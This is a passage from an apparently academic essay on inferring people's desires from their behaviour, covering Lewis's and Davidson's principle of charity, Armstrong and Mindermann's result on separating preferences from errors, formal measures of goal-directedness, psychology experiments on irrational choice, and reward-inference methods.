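The constraints do not directly yield the sensible account either. The rationalization principle requires that eating the cake had the highest expected utility for her, so she must have wanted it more than she wanted to be healthy, at least while it was in front of her. To treat it as a lapse, the interpreter has to relax that principle so that the woman's values and words fit the other constraints. Lewis expected such compromises, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

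Lewis applied charity to desires at an earlier stage than Davidson did. In Lewis's reconstruction of Davidson's method, the interpreter translates a speaker's sentences before she uses his behaviour to work out his desires. Lewis preferred to work out beliefs and desires first, from all behaviour, including speech, and then assign meanings. The interpreter therefore has to judge what the speaker could reasonably want before she understands anything he says.

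Lewis later decided that he had put the problem too individualistically. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compared Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In other calculators of the same model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. The faulty calculator also stores that number when it is in that state, even if the state no longer has its usual effects. Similarly, Karl wants fame if he is in the state that is a desire for fame in people generally, even if an interpretation of Karl alone would not ascribe that desire to him. This allows for unusual individuals, but it does not exclude the greedy account, because an interpreter could still hold that everyone always wants to do whatever they do.

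### Perverse desires that fit perfectly

Lewis listed charity as one constraint among several in 1974, and in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) he argued that the interpreter cannot do without it. He called the requirement that attitudes rationalise behaviour a principle of fit, and showed that an interpretation can satisfy this principle perfectly while ascribing appalling desires.

He represented an interpretation by two functions. C gives the probability that Karl assigns to each possible world (each complete way things might be) before he has any evidence. V gives the value he places on each world. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence Karl gets, he does something with at least as high an expected value as any alternative. Two worlds are equivalent if Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Fit depends only on the total probability and the probability-weighted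 average value of each group of equivalent worlds. An interpreter can therefore swap both the probabilities and the values of two equivalent worlds, and the interpretation will fit as well as before.

Suppose Karl can send money to a distant hospital or keep it, and will never find out what happens to the patients. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the probability and value of a world.

| What Karl does | What happens to the patients | Reasonable interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
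|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the money | They recover | 0.4, 10 | 0.1, −10 |
| Sends the money | They suffer | 0.1, −10 | 0.4, 10 |
| Keeps the money | They recover | 0.1, 10 | 0.4, −10 |
| Keeps the money | They suffer | 0.4, −10 | 0.1, 10 |

On the reasonable interpretation, Karl hopes the patients will recover and thinks the money will help. Sending it is worth (0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 6, and keeping it is worth −6. The perverse interpretation gives the same totals, but on it Karl hopes the patients will suffer and thinks the money will make them suffer. If he reads a leaflet about the hospital's cures, and does so in all four worlds, then on the perverse interpretation he takes it as a sign that the money will do harm. Asking him what he hopes for can't settle which interpretation is right, because his answer, "I hope they get better", is more behaviour, and he gives it in all four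 worlds.

This argument goes further than the one from the sign-reversed twin, because the perverse Karl is rational by the standards of decision theory, whereas an interpreter could reject the twin's planner as irrational. Lewis's definition of fit is also weak enough to allow a Karl who values every world equally. All his options would be tied for best, so anything he did would fit. Lewis called the simplifications in his model "dire", but conjectured that a more realistic model would still allow perverse interpretations.

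To exclude them, Lewis relied on charity again, now as a presumption that Karl's attitudes are ones we would consider reasonable for someone who had lived his life. He added that these attitudes must have eligible content, which depends on how natural the properties involved are, meaning how well they mark real similarities between things. Being green is much more natural than being grue, which means being green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis compared a basic desire for long life with a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Everything Karl has done may be consistent with the odder desire, but charity requires us to ascribe the simpler one unless something favours the other.

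Eligibility works well against the greedy account, because the actions that the woman supposedly wants have nothing in common except that she performs them. But it does not help with the perverse Karl, because suffering is as natural a property as recovery. To rule him out, the interpreter must presume that people who have lived ordinary lives do not usually want strangers to suffer, which is an assumption about their values. So a charitable interpreter must assume both that desires are for reasonably natural things and that people can see some good in most of those things.

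### The principle of humanity

Lewis also called this kind of charity "humanity", and cited the American philosopher Richard Grandy, who proposed a principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973). An interpreter who follows this principle ascribes to someone the attitudes she would have had in his place, including mistaken ones.

Suppose a doctor wrongly tells a man that he is allergic to eggs, and the man turns down a slice of cake. The interpreter knows that he is not allergic. If charity simply maximised agreement, she would assume that he knows this too and conclude that he does not like cake. Under the principle of humanity, she ascribes the false belief to him, because she would also have believed the doctor. That belief explains his refusal even if he likes cake very much, so she need not conclude that he dislikes it.

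The principle can also cover failures to act on one's desires. An interpreter who has often eaten cake and regretted it can recognise the same lapse in someone else, and so arrive at the sensible account. In the planner formalism, she uses herself as a model of both the woman's planner and the woman's rewards, so this principle comes closer than a demand for consistency to providing what the theorem shows is needed. But she has to know which of her own choices were lapses, and she cannot learn that from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. An interpreter who fails to notice a bias in herself will probably mistake it for a preference in others.

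It is also unclear how much of her own outlook the interpreter should keep when she imagines being in the other person's place. If she dislikes raw eel and keeps her own tastes, she will expect everyone to refuse it, but she can't imagine having the other person's tastes unless she already knows them. Lewis proposed keeping basic values fixed and varying beliefs, while allowing for some differences that upbringing causes but common sense cannot predict. This is vague, but a more exact rule would require a theory of how people come to value things.

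### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Computer scientists have tried to attribute goals to agents without assuming what is worth wanting. They judge a proposed goal by how well it predicts what the agent does, how simply it can be stated and how competently the agent pursues it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device that merely responds to its inputs. The method starts with even odds and compares how well each hypothesis predicts the system's movements. In the tests, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon,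 although 36 would have been enough, the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because a simple device would have had trouble getting there.

The method depends on a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible goal in advance. In the tests, the only possible goals were the four balloons. This excludes the greedy account, since making exactly those moves is not on the list. But it also excludes wanting to avoid walls, which Orseau and colleagues admit is a tempting description of a triangle that turned whenever it met one. In a more general version, they consider every goal that a computer could represent and treat simpler goals as more probable. This favours natural properties, much as Lewis's eligibility does, provided that the programming language has short expressions for them. In a language with a basic word for "grue" and none for "green", grue things would be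 the simpler goal.

They also allow the agent to make mistakes at any rate from 0 to 1, and treat every rate as equally likely. With only two actions, a rate of 1 means always taking the worse one. Their formula would then give someone who always defeats a goal the same score as someone who always achieves it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out a similar property of their own measure, which scores a goal by how much better it predicts behaviour than random guessing does. A mouse that goes towards some cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores the maximum, 0.69. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. This correction would exclude the anti-greedy planner,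 but it relies on the assumption that agents tend to get what they want.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy builds competence into the definition of having a goal. In her proposal, an agent has a goal to the extent that any policy achieving the goal as well as the agent does must be much more complex than the goal and the agent's beliefs together. Complexity includes computing time and memory as well as program length. Suppose that a program can state the goal of winning at chess in 5,000 bits, but no program shorter than a million bits can play as well as a certain machine in the time available. The machine then scores highly for that goal. The greedy account's reward function is about as complex as the machine's policy, so the machine scores close to zero for it. The complexity of beliefs counts because an observer could otherwise attribute to the machine an ordinary goal and a belief that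 any move other than the one it makes would lead to disaster. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* also combines a goal's complexity with competence, which it measures by how widely the agent reaches the goal across different environments.

Each of these measures assumes a list or ranking of possible goals, a tendency to succeed, or a penalty for computing time, none of which behaviour alone can establish. None of the measures requires a goal to be sensible, so a man who skilfully pursued his own ruin could score very well. That may be an advantage when the agent is a machine or an unfamiliar animal, for which a human idea of a sensible goal could be misleading.

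But it makes the measures less useful for the woman and her cake. "Eat cake and walk home" and "stay healthy" are both simple goals, but she achieves the first perfectly and the second less well. An observer who looked only for simple goals that she pursues competently would have little reason to think she has a weakness for cake.

### The interpreter's culture

If charity has to include a view about what is worth wanting, it may just impose the interpreter's culture on everyone else. The objection is strongest where it affects which actions count as mistakes. Suppose an interpreter grew up where it is insulting to decline food from a friend. She may think the woman was right to eat the cake and would have been foolish to decline it. An interpreter from a town full of dieters may see the same act as weakness. Both can attribute the same basic values to the woman, such as health and friendship,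 and still disagree about which of her choices served them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research finding that basic intuitions about rationality also vary between cultures, so an interpreter cannot avoid the problem by limiting charity to coherence.

Lewis anticipated the complaint that the interpreter has only her own opinion of what Karl ought to want. He replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" She does need some standard, and she cannot set aside all her opinions. But his reply does not show that her standard is right for Karl, or that she should apply it with much confidence.

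A better reply is that sophisticated charity already takes culture into account. The interpreter should expect Karl to have desires that his life, including his upbringing, would make reasonable. If people in his village bury food with their dead, she need not conclude that they want to waste it, since they may want to honour the dead or believe that the dead get hungry. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, goes further and argues that charity constrains a translator only in the early stages. Even then, he treats it as a special case of the principle of explicability, that translators should ascribe beliefs and practices they can explain. Once an anthropologist knows how a community teaches its children and settles its disputes, she can ascribe a desire she finds neither sensible nor attractive, provided she can explain how people there came to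 have it.

This reduces but doesn't remove the influence of the interpreter's values. Her explanations will assume that people learn from their parents, care what their neighbours think and try to avoid pain. She could give up these assumptions if the evidence required it, but she has to start with some of them. Lewis would add that at least the preference for natural properties has nothing to do with culture, because he thought naturalness was an objective feature of the world. If he was right, cultural bias cannot explain why we ascribe a desire for long life rather than the version with an exception for Mondays. But objective naturalness does not show which natural things are worth wanting.

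Loosening charity too far causes the opposite problem. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that if interpreters adjust Karl's beliefs and desires to fit whatever he does, any behaviour will trivially confirm Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization. The greedy account shows how this can happen, since it makes anyone a reasonable agent by tailoring the desires to the behaviour. Charity rules something out only if interpreters will not ascribe certain desires without special evidence.

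Some of these assumptions depend more on culture than others. An interpreter from almost anywhere would deny that the woman wants to lock herself out, or that people who give to hospitals usually hope to hurt the patients. Interpreters would agree much less that she should have declined the cake. An interpreter can reasonably use charity to reject the greedy account of her whole life and still be unsure whether eating the cake was a mistake.

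## Whether an agent must be rational to have desires

Davidson thought that a creature that was not largely rational would have no beliefs or desires, so charity's presumption of rationality could not be false of anyone with a mind. His critics think that how rational people are is an empirical question, and psychologists have found a good deal of irrationality. Davidson knew this kind of research well, since he had run some of the early experiments on choice.

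### Davidson's experiments

Those experiments built on one that the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a psychology student, Philip Nogee, ran at Harvard in 1949. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they gave ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard a dollar per session to gamble with at poker dice. A player could refuse each gamble or risk 5 cents to win a stated sum. If he accepted a gamble half the times they offered it, Mosteller and Nogee counted him as indifferent between accepting and refusing it. Assuming that he maximised expected utility, they used these results to calculate how much he valued various sums of money, and then predicted his choices among more complicated gambles. The predictions were disappointing in detail but right in their general direction. One undergraduate chose so erratically that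 they could not calculate any utilities for him, though presumably he still wanted to win.

Mosteller and Nogee told the players the true odds and assumed that the players believed them. But other psychologists had found that gamblers tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and Davidson and his Stanford colleague Patrick Suppes wanted to allow for this. Neither had run an experiment before, as Suppes recalled in *Memories of Donald Davidson*, so they brought in Sidney Siegel, a graduate student in psychology. In 1954 they tested nineteen male students by Ramsey's method, which needs an event that a person believes to degree one half. Some students might have favoured heads over tails, so instead of a coin they used dice with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three. They obtained utility scales for fifteen of the students, and concluded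 in *Decision Making* (1957) that the results supported expected utility theory.

A second experiment, in 1955, was less successful. Davidson and Suppes asked seven music students to choose among gambles with classical records as prizes, and many of the choices were intransitive, or circular, like the preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa. Moscati suggests that most of the students found the records too similar. This is plausible, but it shows how hard it is to test whether people's preferences are consistent, since an experimenter can always blame the records for inconsistent choices while crediting consistent ones to the students' preferences.

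Davidson described a later experiment in *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974). He and Merrill Carlsmith had people choose between every pair from a small set of options, and repeated the series over six sessions. The options were complicated enough that people could not remember their earlier choices, and nobody received a payoff until the end. The early sessions contained many intransitive choices, but by the sixth almost none remained. A theory on which people have fixed, consistent preferences from the start therefore made false predictions. But people became more consistent without being rewarded for it, as one would expect if they were working out what they preferred as they chose.

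Davidson came to think that experimenters could not test a theory of choice without interpreting what people say. If a man takes an apple instead of a pear, he may be choosing what is red, what is on his left or what he saw first, and the experimenter usually relies on words to find out which. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) replied that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes, and researchers have learned a lot about animals' preferences for different foods and sugar solutions without asking them anything. Suppes was right that an experimenter can swap the fruit around and see whether the man still takes the apple. But this shows what he prefers only if his preference stays the same from one trial to the next, so even the simplest test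 of preference has to assume that the person is a little consistent.

### Two errors that persist

From the 1970s, psychologists looked for situations in which people reliably break the rules of probability and decision theory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1983. They described Linda, a single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

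No set of probabilities can represent that answer. If a student gave a probability of 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.1 that she is a feminist bank teller, the probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist would have to be −0.05. Davidson's procedure for working out a speaker's language relies on coherent degrees of belief, so it would fail here. Yet we can easily say roughly what the students believed, which is that Linda sounded like a feminist and not like a bank teller.

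A charitable interpreter might suspect that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, or "likely" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tried to exclude such readings by asking people which description they would bet on, and 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. But wording does affect how often people make the error. In another problem, 65 per cent gave a higher estimate for the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the percentage who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent made this error. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that most of the apparent errors came from people misunderstanding the wording. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and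 found that the errors still occurred with some wordings that asked for numbers of people.

Preference reversals bear more directly on desire. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average. Students often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

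Suppose a student chooses a safer bet over a long shot but values the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. She then prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. A trader could profit by selling her the long shot, swapping it for the safer bet, and buying the safer bet back for less than she paid for the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reported that it persisted, even with real money. But when Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu actually traded with people in this way, in experiments published in 1990, the reversals soon became rare. As in the Carlsmith experiment, people became more consistent with practice, though this time being inconsistent lost them money.

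These results show that many people regularly break rules that Davidson considered part of having beliefs and preferences. Nobody concluded that the students had no beliefs about Linda or did not want money. Davidson could reply that psychologists recognised the errors only because they assumed that the students understood the questions, tried to answer them and preferred winning $16 to losing $2.

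### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich objected that irrational believers can be found outside the laboratory. Dennett had said that when predictions fail, people first revise the information or goals they have ascribed, but Stich thought this was untrue of familiar mistakes. If a boy selling lemonade gives Stich the wrong change, Stich first thinks that the boy is not yet good at sums. He doesn't suppose that the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him out of 2 cents.

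Dennett's rule that agents have the desires they ought to have also has counterexamples. Stich describes a man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives but stares at a bar at the checkout, buys it and eats it. Another man dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. The spider is worth nothing and he doesn't think it is pretty. It would be harsh to call his desire irrational, but there is no obvious sense in which he ought to have it. Stich adds that if beliefs had to be rational, psychologists who study errors of reasoning would be talking nonsense.

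Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* by asking what exactly the boy believes. Suppose that lemonade costs 12 cents a glass, and the boy takes a quarter and hands back a dime and a penny, which is 11 cents instead of 13. Several beliefs would explain this:

- He thinks that 12 from 25 leaves 11. He should then also accept that 11 and 12 make 25.
- He thinks that a quarter is worth 23 cents. He should then be willing to exchange one for 23 pennies.
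- He thinks that the price is 14 cents. He should then be surprised by his own sign.
- He thinks that he has handed over 13 cents. He should then insist on this until someone counts the coins with him.

The boy may do none of these things. If someone asks him what a quarter is worth, he may say 25 cents at once, then look at the coins and blush. Dennett concluded that when someone makes a mistake like this, there may be no exact belief to ascribe. A customer can say that the boy slipped up, but a fuller explanation would have to describe how children do subtraction, not just what this boy believes.

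Dennett's answer is a good one about the boy's belief, but it doesn't apply to his desire. The boy clearly wants to give the right change, and the customer can know this without deciding what went wrong with the sum. Dennett therefore concedes much of what Stich wanted, because a lapse in rationality can make the attitudes most closely connected to it unclear without affecting how clear the others are.

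The customer does have to decide that the wrong change was a lapse. An observer who insisted that the boy was rational would conclude that he wanted the extra 2 cents. Watching more sales could help, because a boy who is bad at sums should give too much change about as often as too little, while a cheat should nearly always give too little. But this check works only if a boy who wants to keep money tends to act in ways that let him keep it.

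Stich thought people could attribute beliefs and desires without an ideal of rationality, because they measure others against themselves. A customer understands a mistake in subtraction because he makes such mistakes too. This view resembles Grandy's principle of humanity, and it explains why some errors are much harder to accept than others. Stich imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Most people would look for a hidden motive, because they cannot imagine making that mistake themselves.

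### Prediction without rationality

Fodor and Lepore rejected the view that ascribing attitudes is inherently normative. On that view, an interpreter must represent people as thinking and wanting what they should. Dennett had argued that an observer could not predict what a mouse would do without presuming that it draws conclusions from its beliefs. Fodor and Lepore replied that predictions would still be useful if the mouse drew the right conclusion only 87 per cent of the time. The mouse's rationality would then also be an ordinary fact, which observers could discover and would not have to presume.

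Some predictions about people don't depend on their rationality. The moon looks larger to everyone when it is near the horizon than when it is overhead, and we can predict this without knowing whether any reasoning is involved. A chess player who knows that her opponent always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, can predict that he will fall for the next one without understanding what is wrong with how he plans his moves. Someone who knows that the newsboy intends to deliver the paper tomorrow, and that people usually do what they intend, can expect it to arrive without asking why it is rational for him to bring it. Each prediction rests on a law, or at least a reliable generalisation, about what people in a given mental state go on to think or do.

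Suppes gave an example of such a law with real mathematics in it. Suppose a child is learning to recognise isosceles triangles. Until she grasps the idea, she answers each question correctly with probability *p*. After each question she has a probability *c* of grasping it, and from then on she always answers correctly. The probability that her answer to question *n* is correct is then

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

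If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, this gives 0.5 for the first question, 0.6 for the second and 0.93 for the tenth. Suppes counted this as a law about beliefs because what the child learns becomes part of her beliefs about the world, but the law does not require her to make any inferences.

Davidson denied that there are strict laws about attitudes. But as Fodor and Lepore point out, his argument for that denial assumed that charity is essential to ascribing attitudes, so he could not use the absence of such laws to defend charity without arguing in a circle.

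Fodor and Lepore's examples show that people can predict behaviour without presuming rationality, once they know what attitudes someone has. The examples are less convincing about how anyone finds out what those attitudes are. A psychologist who tests Suppes's law has to assume that the child understands the question and is trying to get it right. A contrary child who grasped the idea but gave wrong answers on purpose would seem not to have learned it. Fodor and Lepore can accept that psychologists begin with assumptions like these and still deny that a child must meet them to have beliefs. The examples of the lemonade seller and the newsboy do not settle whether a child must, because both boys are rational in nearly every other respect.

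### Acting against one's own judgement

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson discussed an example of irrational action from Freud. A man in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man goes back even though he thinks that, all things considered, it is not worth the trouble.

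Plato's Socrates held that nobody knowingly does what is worse, so the man must have thought that going back was best. On another old view, some alien force overpowers people who act like this, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children. The first view makes the man rational, while the second implies that he did not act intentionally. Davidson wanted to say that the man acted intentionally, for a reason, and irrationally.

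Davidson's solution was that the man's wish to move the branch is a reason for going back, though the man thinks it weaker than his reasons for staying on the tram. The wish also causes him to ignore his principle that he should do what he judges best overall. It gives him a motive for ignoring the principle, but no reason to think the principle wrong. Davidson compared this to one person influencing another. If a man grows a beautiful flower to lure his neighbour into his garden, his wish causes her visit, but her reason for coming is that she wants to see the flower. He suggested that a single mind can contain partly independent groups of attitudes, each fairly coherent, that affect one another in this way.

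The woman who gives in to cake fits this account. But an interpreter can say that she acted against her own judgement only with some basis for ascribing that judgement to her, such as what she says, what she regrets and how she eats on other days. If she ate cake at every opportunity and nothing else she did suggested that she cared about her health, the interpreter would have no lapse to explain.

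In *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985), Davidson illustrated the same point with a mistake of his own. He lived in a row of identical houses in Princeton and once walked into the house next door, thinking it was his. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it kind of her to do so in his house. When he saw unfamiliar furniture, he thought his wife had been rearranging things. He realised where he was only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own. Until then he had reasoned his way around the evidence of his mistake, and the story makes sense because he knew what houses, neighbours and furniture were.

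Davidson imagined arguing with a tenant who prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, the medium one to a small one at $600, and the small one to the large one. If he objects that these preferences are inconsistent, she can reply that consistency is his standard and not hers. He decided that he should never have asked her to accept the standard, because anyone with preferences already accepts it. He held that it is "not an empirical question" whether a creature with attitudes accepts the basic principles of rationality. People can break these principles, but they then depart from their own usual way of thinking.

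The argument is strong against the view that a creature could be irrational in every respect and still have ordinary desires, but it is weaker as a defence of any particular rule. Even if each mistake needs a background of good sense, that background can differ from one mistake to another, so it need not always include the same set of principles. Davidson conceded this when he wrote that there is no definite list of basic principles. Preference reversals can therefore be real and widespread, as long as the people who make them are sensible about enough other things.

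### How much rationality is enough

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the American philosopher Christopher Cherniak tried to say how rational an agent must be to have beliefs and desires. He held that the agent must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that would serve its desires given its beliefs. It must also draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs and get rid of some of the inconsistencies among them.

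Cherniak argued that nobody could meet a perfect standard of rationality. Using truth tables to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent requires considering every combination of true and false. With 138 independent beliefs, there are about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations. He calculated that even a computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish in 20 billion years. Oscar, a safety engineer in another of Stich's examples, can be excused for the same reason when he fails to prevent an explosion. The data on his desk implied danger, but only through a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Oscar and the lemonade seller can both be minimally rational. Otto would fall short only if he missed obvious conclusions most of the time.

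"Some" is a very undemanding standard, and Davidson's "largely" is more demanding but no more exact. Lillehammer reads Davidson as treating coherence as a matter of degree, so that the less coherent someone's attitudes are, the less definite it is what they think. This fits cases like the boy's sum, but it also means that an interpreter cannot expect the argument to set a minimum level of coherence for having attitudes.

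The more of an agent's choices an observer assumes were correct, the fewer ways he has to interpret them. Suppose he watches a woman make 20 choices, each between two options, and wants to know which were mistakes. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to divide them into successes and mistakes. If he assumes that she got more than half right, 431,910 remain, or about 41 per cent. If he assumes that she got at least 16 right, only 6,196 remain, or about 0.6 per cent.

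The stricter assumption is useful to someone trying to help her. Suppose that getting her preferred option is worth 1 to her each time and getting the other is worth −1. A helper who knew nothing about her rationality could not guarantee losing less than 20 of the 40 points at stake. If he could assume she made at most four mistakes, he could copy her choices and lose at most 8. Either assumption rules out the anti-greedy planner, under which all her choices are mistakes.

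But neither assumption shows which choices were the mistakes. If the 6,196 remaining possibilities are equally likely, each of her choices has a 19 per cent chance of being a mistake, whether it was eating the cake or walking home. The greedy account, on which she made no mistakes, is also still possible. The helper who copies her choices copies her mistakes too, including any that matter much more to her than the rest.

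Counting successes also doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, since she might happen to want the cake and the walk she would have chosen anyway. Davidson ruled this out by holding that a desire explains an action only if it helps cause it, but that requirement is about how desires produce actions, not how often people succeed.

Davidson's argument establishes at most that someone with desires usually acts on them, and does so because of them. This rules out interpretations that wholly reverse what people want, which are the most alarming possibilities that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves open. But the argument doesn't show whether someone eats cake out of weakness or because they like it. To tell, an observer needs to know where people tend to go wrong, and the work on Linda and the long shots is that kind of evidence. Psychologists could call those choices errors because they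 had rules of probability and consistency to compare them with, but no such rule forbids eating cake.

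## Whether evidence beyond choices can replace charity

To find out whether the woman was wrong to eat the cake, an observer could ask her what she wants, study her mistakes in tasks where he already knows the goal, experiment on her, or examine her brain. Any of these could rule out explanations that her everyday choices leave open. But he may have to assume something about how sensible she is or what she is likely to want before he can use them.

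### Asking her

One sentence from a person can reveal more about her attitudes than years of watching her eat. If the woman says she meant to refuse the cake because her doctor is worried about her blood sugar, the observer learns of a desire, a belief and how she judges what she did. She can also tell him what she would do in situations that may never arise, such as one in which cake was good for her.

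He can use her remark only if he knows what her words mean. Davidson's *Turing's Test* (1990) discusses this problem. Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In Davidson's simpler version, the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. Davidson agreed that if the object answers in faultless English and seems to know a lot about the world, thought must lie behind its answers, but it might be the thought of a programmer who gave the object rules for putting words together. The object itself might mean something else by the words, or nothing. To find out, the interrogator has to see what the object responds to, for example whether it produces "That's a dog" when there is a dog in front of both of them.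 He is then doing radical interpretation, which relies on charity.

If the woman and the observer grew up speaking the same language, he can take the meanings of her words for granted, but he still has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. A guest on a diet who likes cake may tell her host that she dislikes it. The observer could check whether she also avoids bakeries, but this tests her sincerity only if she tends to act on her desires. Sincere people can also contradict themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students put a higher price on the long shot but chose the safer bet, so an observer would infer opposite preferences from their prices and their choices.

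What people say usually agrees with what they do, and it would be unreasonable to distrust all of it. But this agreement doesn't rule out the sign-reversed twin. On that account, the woman misstates her desires as regularly as she acts against them, so her words still match her actions.

### Tasks with a known goal

Another approach is to start with tasks where the goal is clear. An observer who knows what someone is trying to do can see what errors they make, and then allow for the same errors when their goal is unknown. Modellers did something similar when they assumed that tennis players want to win. Others have estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they want to avoid obstacles.

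Rohin Shah and colleagues made an early attempt to automate this in 2019. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes their method. Shah's group trained a neural network to predict the policies of simulated agents from their reward functions. The agents pursued these rewards on a small grid, often badly, so the network learned to plan with their errors built in. To interpret a new policy, the program adjusted a guessed reward function until the network reproduced that policy. The method has not been extended beyond worlds small enough for a program to list every state.

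Schwarzer and colleagues left out the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah's grid, their method did at least as well as his for every type of agent they tried. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, training the network on 1,280 tasks. For each task, it received 100 recorded movements and the true reward at 10,000 randomly chosen states. It then had to infer the reward for a new task from movements alone, and a separate program learned to act on that reward. A score of 1 meant reaching the goal, and 0 meant getting no closer than at the start.

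In one test, the goal was to pick up an object and put it in a certain place, but the demonstrating arm only reached towards the place without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Programs designed to imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. In another test, the arm moved to a systematically wrong position, which in the extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The network handled this error well because each wrong position still corresponded to one goal. Training could not have helped if the arm had always moved to the centre, whatever the goal.

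The mirrored arm resembles the sign-reversed twin, and a network with enough labelled examples can recognise it. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the labels supply information that behaviour alone cannot. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a suitable network, the inferred rewards approach the best possible estimate from the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of error in the new task as in training. The method also needs many labels. When the arm circled a wrong position, the score for picking up and placing objects was 0.78 with the full training set, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each.

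Schwarzer and colleagues could label the goals because they had programmed them. With a person, the observer has to set a goal and assume that she adopts it. Suppose he asks the woman to get to the station as fast as she can, and she takes the street past the bakery unless another route is at least five minutes quicker. She may underestimate how much time the other route saves, or she may like the smell of bread. If he records a taste as an error, he will discount it when he interprets her other choices. So he must assume that during the task she cares only about the goal he set.

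That assumption is reasonable for a short, dull task with a good prize, but much less so for a task involving cake. He can't learn how temptation affects her from a game in which nothing tempts her, and if he adds cake, he no longer knows that the prize is all she wants.

### Changing what happens

An experimenter can also alter the results of someone's choices and see how she responds. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied what this adds in a mathematical model of a person who repeatedly chooses among slot machines. She wants to win but doesn't know how often each machine pays. After every play, she updates her beliefs about the machine she played. To choose the next one, she draws a random guess at each machine's payout rate from her current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest guess. The observer sees which machines she plays, but not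 whether they pay.

Suppose two machines pay on 50 and 80 per cent of plays, and the player mistakes half of her losses for wins. She will then see wins on 75 per cent of plays at the first machine and 90 per cent at the second. A second player who sees every result correctly, but whose machines pay on 75 and 90 per cent of plays, has the same experiences with the same probabilities. If the two players began with the same beliefs, they will make any given series of choices with the same probability, so watching them for longer cannot tell us which is which. In simulations, several statistical methods were used to identify the biased player from up to 800 choices, and all were right about half the time.

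In general, if a player sees a win as a win with probability *u* and a loss as a win with probability *v*, a machine that pays with probability μ seems to her to pay with probability *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ). A player who mistakes every win for a loss and every loss for a win would come to prefer a machine that pays 50 per cent of the time to one that pays 80 per cent. She would behave exactly like a player who saw every result correctly and whose machines paid 50 and 20 per cent of the time.

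An observer who could see the payouts would know what kind of world each of these players was in, and so could tell them apart. The result therefore assumes an observer who knows less than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows how the environment works. The unknown is also different, since every player in the model wants to win and the observer is trying to find out how well she perceives the results.

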